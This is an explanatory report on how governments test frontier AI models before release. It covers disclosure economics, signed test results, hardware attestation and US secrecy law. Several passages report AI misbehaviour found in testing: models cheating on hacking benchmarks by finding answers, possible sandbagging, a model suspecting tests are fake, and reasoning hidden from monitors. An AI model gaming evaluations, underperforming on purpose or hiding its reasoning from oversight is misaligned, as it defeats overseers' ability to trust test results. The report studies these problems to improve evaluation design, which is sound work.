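Economists have studied a similar problem, in which sellers know more about their products than buyers do. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers can infer poor quality from a seller's silence. The argument needs three conditions: buyers know that the seller has the information, the seller can prove what it says, and the proof costs nothing.

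Suppose a government tester gives every model a safety score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and everyone knows that every model has a score. If all developers stayed silent, the public would assume an average score of 0.5, so any developer with a higher score would gain by publishing it. The remaining silent models would then average 0.25, which gives developers scoring between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

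Outsiders often don't know whether a government test took place. Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described internal and external attempts to break the model's safeguards but did not name a government tester. If the card had left out the UK findings, most readers would have had no reason to suspect an omission until the institute published its post.

Developers' safety policies also give outsiders little help in interpreting a company's silence about a government test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Many of the commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them. If a company promises only to consider outside testing "as appropriate", its silence is not suspicious, as it would be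 if the company had firmly promised to publish every government result.

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that bad results can stay hidden when outsiders are unsure whether there is anything to disclose. Some silent developers have bad results and others have none, and outsiders cannot tell which are which.

Let *q* be the share of models that the government tests, and let *c* be the score below which a tested developer stays silent. The silent group then contains:

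- untested models, which make up a share 1 − *q* of all models and have an average score of 1/2;
- tested models with low scores, which make up a share *qc* and have an average score of *c*/2.

The average score of the whole silent group is therefore

[(1 − *q*)/2 + *qc*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qc*].

A developer whose score is exactly *c* does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal *c*. Solving the equation gives

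*c* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

| Share of models tested | Developers stay silent below | Share of all models with no published score | Share of those that are hiding a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 100%, and everyone knows it | 0 | 0% | None |

Even when the government tests nine in ten models, developers with scores below about 0.24 can still stay silent about their results. Testing more models helps, but some developers can hide low scores this way unless outsiders know that every model has been tested.

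### What a notice of testing would add

A notice that a model had been tested would prevent its developer's silence from being mistaken for a lack of testing, even if the notice left out the result. Suppose the government tests half of all models. Without a notice, the public should assume that a silent developer's model scores about 0.41. If a notice then shows that the model was tested, the public can infer that the developer is hiding a score, and the estimate falls to about 0.21, the average for developers that do so. Developers with scores above 0.21 would now do better by publishing, and the Grossman and Milgrom argument begins to apply again.

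If a developer receives the notice of a government test privately and can choose whether to show it, a developer with a bad result will withhold both the notice and the result. To prevent this, the tester would have to publish a notice for every model it tests, preferably on a fixed schedule. Signing each notice would make it harder for the tester to withdraw one quietly after a complaint.

Notices would also make testing less attractive to developers. In the example where half of models are tested, a tested developer can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so on average the public treats its model as if it scored 0.59, compared with 0.41 for an untested developer's model. If the tester publishes notices, both averages become 0.5 and the advantage of being tested disappears. This is a serious drawback while testing is voluntary. Developers that refused testing might attract suspicion,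 since they probably have some idea of how their models would do, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

The model also assumes that a test produces a single score that everyone reads the same way. Astra's results do not fit on one scale. The institute found no sabotage of safety research, a 12% rate of attacks in one set of conditions, and a large increase in Astra's control over its own reasoning. A developer could publish only the first finding, and readers could not detect the omission from a notice containing only the word "tested". The notice should at least list the subjects tested, such as biology, cyber attacks or alignment.

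Developers are sometimes willing to disclose results that look bad for safety. A high score on a dangerous ability can help sell a model, because the skills that help an attacker break into a network also help a customer defend one. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level. OpenAI also published the institute's unflattering findings on supply-chain attacks, perhaps because it valued openness or expected the institute to publish them anyway.

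Secrecy rules are a bigger problem for the argument. A confidentiality agreement or classification order may forbid a developer to publish an excellent result, and outsiders can't tell that developer from an untested one. The same formula applies if *q* means the share of models whose developers have a result and are free to publish it. If the government tested every model but barred half of the developers from speaking, the others could still withhold scores below 0.41. Worse, a bare notice would unfairly make the barred developers look as if they were hiding something. The tester could avoid this by stating in the notice whether the developer is free to publish the result.

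Timing can similarly mislead readers, as with the three-month wait for Astra's cyber results. A notice should therefore include the dates and whether the work is finished.

The argument also depends on readers being suspicious of a notice without a result, and many would probably take it as a seal of approval instead. The tester could reduce that risk by stating on the notice that testing does not imply approval and whether the developer has agreed to publish the result. Outsiders would still learn from the notice that a result exists, which they often cannot find out today, and would have a specific question to ask the developer.

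## Technical designs and prototypes for a signed test result

A signed test result needs more detail than a notice of testing, which can be a few lines long. A reader with only the signed file should be able to tell which model the institute tested, how staff ran the test, and whether the result is still valid. The December 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example to work through because the institute disclosed a lot about the test, including a setup error that a signed version would have to record.

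### The fields, filled in for GPT-6.2 Astra

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) relayed many details from the institute's technical report. The model started on a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. It could reach the fictional company's network but had no login details for it. The institute gave the model no guidance beyond its goal, which was to take control of the Windows computers in the research division by recovering the administrator's NT hash, a scrambled form of the password.

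The table arranges the public facts as a signed result might. Where it has "none known", the institute may well hold the information privately.

| Field | Entry for GPT-6.2 Astra | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Model digest | None known | No |
| Model version | A pre-release version | Partly |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off | In outline |
| Test suite and version | Zero Energy, with software updates from before September 2026 | Partly; no version number known |
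| Settings and tools | Kali Linux computer, no login details, internet off, median of 73.1 million tokens per run | Partly; no spending limit known |
| Departures from the plan | Router fault that gave the model extra access | Yes |
| Number of runs | 12 started, 12 finished | Yes |
| Result | 12 successes; true success rate at least 78% at 95% confidence | Yes; the 78% follows from the count |
| Dates | Tested 10 to 13 November 2026, published 1 December | Yes |
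| Signer | Cyber and Autonomous Systems team | Team name only; no signature known |
| Expiry | None known | No |
| Corrections and withdrawal | No formal procedure known | No |

The most serious gap is the identity of the model. Constantin gave the test dates and said the institute had used a pre-release version, but a developer can produce several such versions in the weeks before a launch. "Cyber safeguards off" is also ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI switched off the filters around the model, which would leave the weights and their digest unchanged, or that it supplied a version with fewer trained-in refusals, which would have different weights. Both are plausible, since, according to Thesis9, OpenAI's system card describes a more permissive version for approved security users.

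The settings don't include the point at which the institute would have stopped a run that was making no progress. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra shows only how many tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words) a typical run used, which is a rough measure of how much work the model did. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and without that limit, readers can't tell how much work it was allowed to do before a run was stopped.

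GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs had a median time of 15.4 hours and a fastest time of 5.3, so they must have taken at least 124 hours in total. Testing lasted four days, or 96 hours, so some runs overlapped. This is harmless if each run had its own fresh copy of the network. If two runs shared a copy, the first model could have left a way in for the second, and the 12 results would no longer be independent. A signed result should therefore state whether staff reset the network for each run. It should also give the number of runs started as well as the number finished, since a tester could otherwise improve a score by leaving out failed runs.

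It can also be unclear who the signer is. On the report's web page, AISI credits a team, names no individual authors, and lists itself as part of DSIT, although the government broke up that department in July. The American centre has changed its name twice since June 2025. The key issuer would have to tie each key to a legal body and ensure that old signatures can still be checked after future reorganisations.

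### Recording the setup error

The institute intended the model to start outside the company network and first break into one of its public-facing computers. Zorz explained that a fault in the simulated router let the model forge connections that seemed to come from inside, so it could reach protected internal services directly. A signed result that gave the starting point as "outside the network, no login details" would mislead readers even though both details were true.

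An honest entry might read: "Intended start: outside the network. Actual start: outside, but able to forge internal connections because of a router fault. This should be treated as an attack by an intruder who already has a foothold." The entry should also give the number of successful runs that used the fault. The mistake would hardly matter if ten of the 12 succeeded without it, but if all 12 depended on it, the test would provide little evidence about breaking in from outside.

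The same field should cover deliberate compromises in the test setup. Staff turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in a computer's memory, because it did not work well in the simulated network. The models were trying to obtain a login secret. Credential Guard might not have protected that one, but a security specialist would want to know it was off.

A digest of the network's configuration files would not have caught the router fault, because it would have been computed from files that already contained the faulty settings and would have matched at every later check. It would only have helped afterwards, by letting an outside expert confirm that the network under inspection was the one the models had attacked.

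In this case the institute disclosed the fault in the report itself. If it had instead signed the result on 13 November and noticed the fault a week later, editing the file would have broken the signature. The institute would have had to sign a second statement containing the digest of the original and explaining the correction. The original would still pass a signature check, so people who received only the original would have no warning unless the institute also kept a public list of corrected and withdrawn results and the verification software checked it.

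An expiry date limits the harm when nobody checks the list. It makes little sense for the bare score, because it will always be true that the model succeeded 12 times in November 2026. Conclusions about how dangerous the model is do go out of date, since people find better ways to use it and defenders update their systems. The institute could put an expiry date on these conclusions but not on the scores.

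### Three strengths of claim

A government tester could sign a statement that a test took place, that the model got a certain score, or that the model is below a danger threshold, with weaker evidence for each claim than for the one before it.

The institute needs little more than its own records to sign a statement that it tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The only fact it may have to take on trust is which model the developer connected.

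Whoever signs the score also needs to know that the successes were genuine. In Zero Energy, the final answer is easy to check, because a recovered password hash is either right or wrong, but it is harder to establish how the model got it. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, at the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, with models searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

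Instructing the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models the instructions made cheating more common in some cases. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. One by NIST found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, the set of challenges that the American centre used to test o1. A signed score should therefore come with a record of who checked the logs and how thoroughly.

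The institute had cut off the internet in Zero Energy, so no model could look up a solution. But the router fault shows that hacking and cheating can be hard to tell apart in this kind of test. A model that uses a weakness nobody planned is doing what a good attacker would do, and here it was also exploiting a mistake in the test.

A few runs can support a claim that a model is above a danger threshold, because one genuine success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions. That is why 12 runs could support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. A claim that a model is below the threshold depends on failures, which are much weaker evidence.

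Suppose a model succeeds in each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate still compatible with the failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%. For ten runs,

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

| Runs, all failures | True success rate could still be |
|---|---|
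| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

An attacker can also keep trying. A model that succeeds in 26% of attempts has a 95% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts, so ten failed test runs give little assurance against an attacker who tries ten times. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of getting in, the tester would need about 584 consecutive failures, or roughly 58 for each attempt the attacker might make.

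At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 584 runs would cost about $98,000, which a government can easily afford. Failed runs would probably cost more, because they continue until they hit the limit. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. At the median length, 584 runs take about 9,000 hours in total, so the institute would need dozens of copies of the network to finish before a release.

More runs do not help if the tester prompts the model poorly. The calculation accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the next user will give the model the same prompts, tools and budget. The institute thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. According to Zorz, it also expected that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human steering the model could improve the Astra models' results. An accurate "below the threshold" claim would need to add "with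 these tools and at most this much computing power", and an attacker has no reason to stay within those limits.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. All the runs would then fail for the same reason, so the hundredth failure would add almost no evidence beyond the first. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra often considered that a test might be fake, and that it could solve long mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning for a monitor to read. Neither finding shows that Astra sandbags, but together they make sandbagging harder to rule out.

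A model may hide an ability during a test. Testers can partly guard against this by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, which may bring the ability out. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the signed result would describe a model that nobody plans to release.

### From the tested model to other versions

Matching digests show that two sets of files are identical, but different digests don't show how much the models differ. Even saving the same weights in another file format changes the digest.

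*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a practical solution to the format problem for grant applications, which arrive in many file types. The design records one digest of the original file and another of a standardised version of its contents. Testers could do the same with weights if everyone agreed on the order and number format for storing them.

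Whether a result carries over depends on what changed:

| Change after the test | New weights digest? | Does the result carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tightens filters or account rules | No | The underlying ability does, but users may get much less of it |
| Developer adds safety training before release | Yes | The ability probably does, but refusals change |
| Someone compresses the model to run on cheaper computers | Yes | Often roughly, but only a retest can show it |
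| Someone fine-tunes a copy | Yes | Not reliably, and the copy may be more dangerous |
| Users add better tools or more computing time | No | The model may do better than the score suggests |
| Developer releases a new checkpoint under the same name | Yes | No |

The case in the last row has already occurred with Claude Mythos Preview, whose two checkpoints scored differently on the same simulated attack. A digest would have immediately distinguished the two checkpoints.

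For GPT-6.2 Astra, the top row matters more. OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards than the institute had faced, so ordinary users cannot simply repeat the test on the public version. Some safeguards are part of the weights and some are not, and *Path to Astra* describes both kinds for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credited new training techniques, which change the weights and so the digest. But it also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered higher risk, so two customers can get different answers to the same request, probably from the same weights.

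A tester could also include the filters, standing instructions and account rules in the digest. That would identify the product more exactly, but the digest would change whenever the developer adjusted a filter, perhaps several times a week. Two separate digests would work better, one for the weights and one for the rest of the product. Readers could then check whether the weights had changed separately from whether anything else had.

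The tested files of an open-weight model are easy to identify, but their later use is almost impossible to track. AISI notes that anyone can remove the safeguards from released weights, share copies and run them on private systems where no one can monitor them. A signed result for the original files would remain valid but would not cover modified copies. Testing such models with the safeguards removed gives a better measure of the risk, although someone could still train a copy to outperform the original.

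### Tests inside trusted hardware

A tester who uses a model over the internet has to trust the developer's digest. Trusted hardware can let the tester check it without the developer handing over the weights.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer. Its memory is encrypted, and even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what is inside. When a program starts there, the processor computes a digest of the code and settings, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Bicakci explains that an outsider can then check that the manufacturer's key chain is valid, that the measurement matches the expected one, and that the signed record contains a fresh random number the outsider sent. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old record. This check is called remote attestation.

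Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) applied this to AI safety tests in *Attestable Audits*. The developer's model weights and the auditor's questions both go into the sealed environment, and neither party sees what the other put in. The test runs there, and the hardware signs a record that ties the result to that model and that test. The prototype ran ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model Meta released in 2024.

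This arrangement suits a government tester that wants to keep its chemistry questions secret from a developer that wants to keep its weights secret. It suits Zero Energy much less well, because the model there worked for hours on a network of many Windows computers, which would not fit neatly with the model inside one sealed environment. The model could run inside while the network stayed outside, but the signed record would then have to cover every message between them.

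Two designs from 2026 extend the idea. The first, by Bicakci, is for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. For each application, the system would produce a signed, timestamped bundle that links the digests of the application to the exact model, scoring rules and output. Auditors could check that the agency used the model and rules it had declared, without applicants learning enough about either to game them. A testing institute has much the same problem, since it needs to show how it tested a model without revealing its private tasks. Bicakci notes that attestation can show that the declared process ran on the declared input, but not that the evaluation was fair or correct.

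Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, built a small working version of the link between a result and a model. A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a security chip that keeps a running record of what a computer has loaded. Sokolov's program put a stand-in digest for the model into that record. It then combined the digest of the result with a fresh random number and had the TPM sign everything together. Sokolov tried four cases:

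- With the expected model and a fresh random number, the checker accepted the record.
- When Sokolov swapped the model digest, the signature was still valid but the checker reported a mismatch.
- When Sokolov replayed an old record, the checker rejected it as out of date.
- When Sokolov altered the result, the signature check failed.

The second case is more valuable for government testing because an ordinary signature would not reveal a swapped model. However, Sokolov used software that imitates a TPM, so the experiment provides no real hardware guarantee. The program also never measured an actual model, and the result under test was fixed in advance.

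A further limit is that a real language model usually picks its words partly at random, so rerunning it on the same question may not give the same answer. As Sokolov notes, the signed record can still tie a given output to a given model, but it can't let outsiders regenerate that output. Even with the random choices recorded, small rounding differences between machines can change the text.

The institute could adapt this method to a test like Zero Energy. The developer runs the model on attested hardware and gives the institute the model's expected digest. At the start of each run, the institute sends a random number, and the hardware returns a signed measurement of the loaded weights. At the end, the hardware signs a digest of the full log. The institute checks both and includes the model digest in its own signed result. If the developer later ran the public product on the same kind of hardware,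 customers could compare the product's model digest with the one in the result.

That would confirm that the released model has the same weights as the tested one. It would also shift some trust to the chip manufacturer, since everyone would depend on its keys and designs. It would not stop a tester from discarding bad runs, because each run produces a separate valid record. To prevent that, the tester would have to number the runs in advance and account for all of them.

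### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. It does not depend on a chip manufacturer. In *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues used zkSNARKs for model evaluations. These are compact zero-knowledge proofs that are quick to check.

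In this design, the developer first commits to a fixed set of weights, much as it would by publishing a digest. It then runs the model on a public set of test inputs and produces a proof that the committed weights produced the outputs. Anyone can confirm the score from the outputs. The weights stay secret, but this version would not protect a government's private questions because the test inputs are public.

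South and colleagues demonstrated the method on a range of real models, all far smaller than today's leading ones. The obstacle is that making the proof takes far more computation than running the model. Two years later, Bicakci still judged this computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Fully homomorphic encryption, which would let a computer run the model on data that stays encrypted, was impractical by several orders of magnitude.

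Proving the result of an agent test would take even more computation, because the proof would have to cover the model's arithmetic for the whole run, and a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. The proof would not show that the simulated network was working as intended, so even a perfect proof of the December result would not have revealed the router fault.

| Approach | What stays secret | Tried on | Main obstacle |
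|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature by the tester | Whatever the tester leaves out | Widely used for software and documents | Readers must trust the tester and the developer's digest |
| Trusted hardware (*Attestable Audits*) | Weights and questions | Llama 3.1 | Trust in the chip manufacturer; hard to fit agent tests inside |
| Attested link between model and result (Sokolov) | Weights | An imitation security chip and a stand-in model digest | No test yet on real hardware |
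| Zero-knowledge proof (South and colleagues) | Weights | Much smaller models than today's leading ones | Cost of making the proof |

### How close these designs are to use

Trusted hardware is already on the market. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure runs language models in sealed environments and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and standing instructions. Anthropic has also published a technical approach. These services mainly protect users' data and the developer's weights, but they rely on the same measurements that a signed test result would need.

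*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen were based on commercial technology already in production. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Even the top rating means only that the building blocks exist, and Ansari assessed separately whether they would withstand someone trying to cheat. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously.

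The ratings hold only when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Cooperation is a reasonable assumption when a developer has volunteered for a British or American test, but much less so when a government wants to convince a rival about a domestic model, because the government making the claim would also control the computers.

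The components are not yet available as a service for test results. According to Ansari, none of three major cloud vendors signs evaluation results. A government tester that wanted attested results would have to arrange the hardware with each developer, but an ordinary signature on a finished report would need no new technology.

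## Official records on secrecy: orders, agreements and disclosure lawsuits

Secrecy rules may limit what a signed test report can contain. The main American rules come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and from an unpublished framework that officials wrote to carry it out. A lawsuit over that framework has forced the government to list some of the records it is withholding and its legal reasons for doing so.

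### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the testing of new models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a secret testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult NIST, which houses the US centre, but NIST does not lead the work.

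Section 3(a) requires the agencies to run a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good models are at cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. The director must first consult several other officials. It is unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model, because a later clause leaves individual cases to "the Federal Government". Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for telling the public.

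Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it;
- help the government choose those trusted partners, which receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, which seem meant mainly to protect the developer from leaks. If so, a developer could let the government publish a signed result, unless the result was classified.

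Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute anyway. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that the same section sets up the benchmark a mandatory system would need.

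The clause limits only section 3. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. It lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI meanwhile launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the voluntary system was really a licensing system, in papers including the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

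This dispute affects what a signed statement that a model is "not covered" would mean. The statement would work as a permit if developers were not allowed to release the model without it, and would otherwise only record a decision.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework was finished. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework was not. Even so, an official told Axios, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

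Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from press reports, which the nonprofit Protect Democracy later gathered in a court filing, its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log any use. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. A covered model would be a closed one whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, though the framework apparently defines neither part of that test clearly.

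Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, that open models are exempt. The framework therefore leaves out the models for which a signed result would be easiest to check.

By mid-October the government had still not published it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside knew whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the UK institute because it temporarily lost access to new American models in September.

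### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent four agencies its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which asked for the framework's text, the legal authority for it and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate fixes for software flaws.

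Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group requested the rules for reviewing models and choosing trusted partners, and said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also asked the court for a fast decision, arguing that each new model would otherwise pass through a review that nobody could examine in time.

The White House science office soon released 132 pages. Almost everything in them was blacked out, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

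The refusal came in a letter dated 30 October on behalf of all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the letter and its index, in which the government had to describe each record it withheld and explain why.

| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
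| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy, and the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as that law. Exemption 5 protects internal advice, presidential communications and lawyers' advice.

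The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. They may have been imprecise, or the government may have classified the document later. The 2009 executive order on classification allows a document to be classified even after someone has requested it, but only with a senior official's involvement. If only a few passages are classified, the government would normally have to release the rest, but according to the letter, no part can be separated.

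The other grounds for withholding the framework also look open to challenge. The 2015 Act mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, and seven pages of government rules don't seem to fit that description. Exemption 5 fits the draft order better than a finished policy that officials had already discussed with companies, although the claim about presidential communications may be stronger.

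Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November. The judge can ask to read the withheld records in private, so a ruling need not rely only on the government's descriptions of them.

Although the index is only a list, it shows that the messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and one day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6. Officials were apparently choosing who could use new models before they had finished the rules for doing so.

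### When the law allows or requires secrecy

Protect Democracy asked for rules, but similar legal grounds for withholding would apply to a test result. Some of these grounds allow an agency to refuse a request but leave it free to publish, while others forbid publication.

| Ground | What it covers | Can the tester still choose to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| US classification | Information whose release could damage national security | No, unless an authorised official declassifies it |
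| US Exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information obtained from a company | Yes, unless another law or agreement forbids it |
| US Trade Secrets Act | Business secrets that officials learn through their work | No, unless the law authorises the disclosure |
| UK national security exemptions | Information from or about the security agencies, and other information where national security requires secrecy | Yes under these exemptions, but official secrets law may forbid it |
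| UK confidence exemption | Information obtained from someone else, where disclosure would be a breach of confidence that they could sue over | Usually only with that person's consent |
| UK commercial interests exemption | Trade secrets and information whose release would probably harm someone's business | Yes, unless another duty forbids it |

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential under the American exemption for business information at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The nondisclosure terms in section 3(b) would help meet that test.

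But the exemption covers only information "obtained from a person", and the government produces a test score itself. An agency could argue that the score reveals something the developer supplied in confidence, since it describes an unreleased model. That argument is stronger for a detailed log of the model's behaviour than for a single number. The Trade Secrets Act also covers business secrets that officials learn by examining something. An official who breaks it can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, so staff at the US centre would be wise to get the developer's written consent before publishing a result.

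The same distinction exists in Britain under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The confidence exemption covers what a developer gave the UK institute, such as internal documents, more clearly than a score the institute worked out. It also applies less clearly to the institute's agreements with developers, because a tribunal has held that a contract negotiated by both sides is not information that one "obtained" from the other. The institute might instead rely on the commercial interests exemption, but it would then have to show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs that in disclosure.

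The same balancing test applies to the general national security exemption, but not to information that the security agencies supplied. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to build Zero Energy, is part of GCHQ, one of those agencies. The institute could therefore refuse to release the centre's contributions without weighing the public interest.

### Four possible secrets

"The test is secret" can refer to the fact that a test happened, its questions, its score or its conclusion. The harm from disclosure differs for each.

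| Possible secret | Who disclosure could harm | Could the tester sign it publicly? |
|---|---|---|
| That a test happened | A developer that has not announced the model | Yes, once the model is public |
| The questions | The public, if they contain dangerous detail, and the tester, which would need new ones | No, but it could sign a digest of them |
| The score | The developer, and the public if it shows attackers which model to use | Sometimes, with the developer's consent |
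| The conclusion | The developer, and the government if it gives away the threshold | Yes, if the government accepts some leakage |

A notice that a test took place is the easiest to publish. But under the American framework, a notice that the government held a model for 30 days would inadvertently reveal the conclusion that the model was covered, because the 30-day access period applies only to covered models. The tester could avoid this by publishing only the date on which it finished.

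A signed digest of the questions would let the tester prove later that it had not swapped them after seeing the results. The tester should add random characters to the questions before computing the digest. Otherwise, someone who guessed a short question could compute its digest and confirm the guess. The digest would not show that the model had taken the test. For that, the tester would need something like the trusted hardware described earlier.

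Developers sometimes reveal officials' conclusions. When OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, readers could tell that officials were worried about the model. A signed conclusion would have been more precise, but the officials' concern was already public.

### How conclusions can reveal a secret threshold

Suppose the secret test gives every model a score, and the government covers any model that scores at least *T*. Outsiders cannot see these scores, but they can see the same models' scores on a public cyber benchmark. For simplicity, assume at first that the two scores are always equal.

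If the government declares that a model scoring 55 is not covered and a model scoring 70 is, outsiders know that

55 < *T* ≤ 70.

If a model scoring 62 then turns out to be covered, the range shrinks to between 55 and 62. Each result for a model scoring in the middle of the range halves it, so *k* such results would narrow a 15-point range to 15/2^*k* points. Four would narrow it to less than one point.

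Ordinary releases would not be so conveniently spaced. If 20 models had random scores between 0 and 100, the gap around the threshold would average about 10 points.

A developer could do much better, because section 3(b) lets it ask about models still under development. It could search for the threshold by submitting several versions with different levels of hacking skill. Keeping the conclusions from the public would not stop this, because the developer would get the answers privately. The developer also has the strongest motive, since it could then train a model to score just below the threshold. The government could limit this by restricting how often each developer can ask, or by changing the threshold from time to time.

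In practice, a public benchmark would only roughly match the secret test. Suppose the secret score differs from the public one by a random error with a standard deviation of five points. The model that scored 55 in public could plausibly have scored as low as 45 on the secret test, and the one that scored 70 as high as 80. The threshold could then be anywhere from about 45 to 80, and outsiders would need many more results to narrow it down.

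The same leakage would help outsiders spot unfair treatment. Suppose the government covered a model with a public score of 55 but not one with a score of 75. This would be consistent only if the secret scores were in the opposite order. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7.1 points, so a 20-point gap would reverse only about once in 400 cases. The public benchmark might have missed a skill that the secret test measured, but outsiders would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

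### The case for secrecy and the case against

The US government defends secrecy on national security grounds. In the October letter, officials claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage". This is plausible for a working attack method or a list of a model's most useful hacking skills, but less convincing for a rule about how long a review lasts.

Testers have a more practical worry that published questions will no longer measure a model's ability, as the cheating in Kouremetis's audit suggests. The UK institute would have to rebuild much of Zero Energy if the details came out. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but publishing most scores would not help a model cheat.

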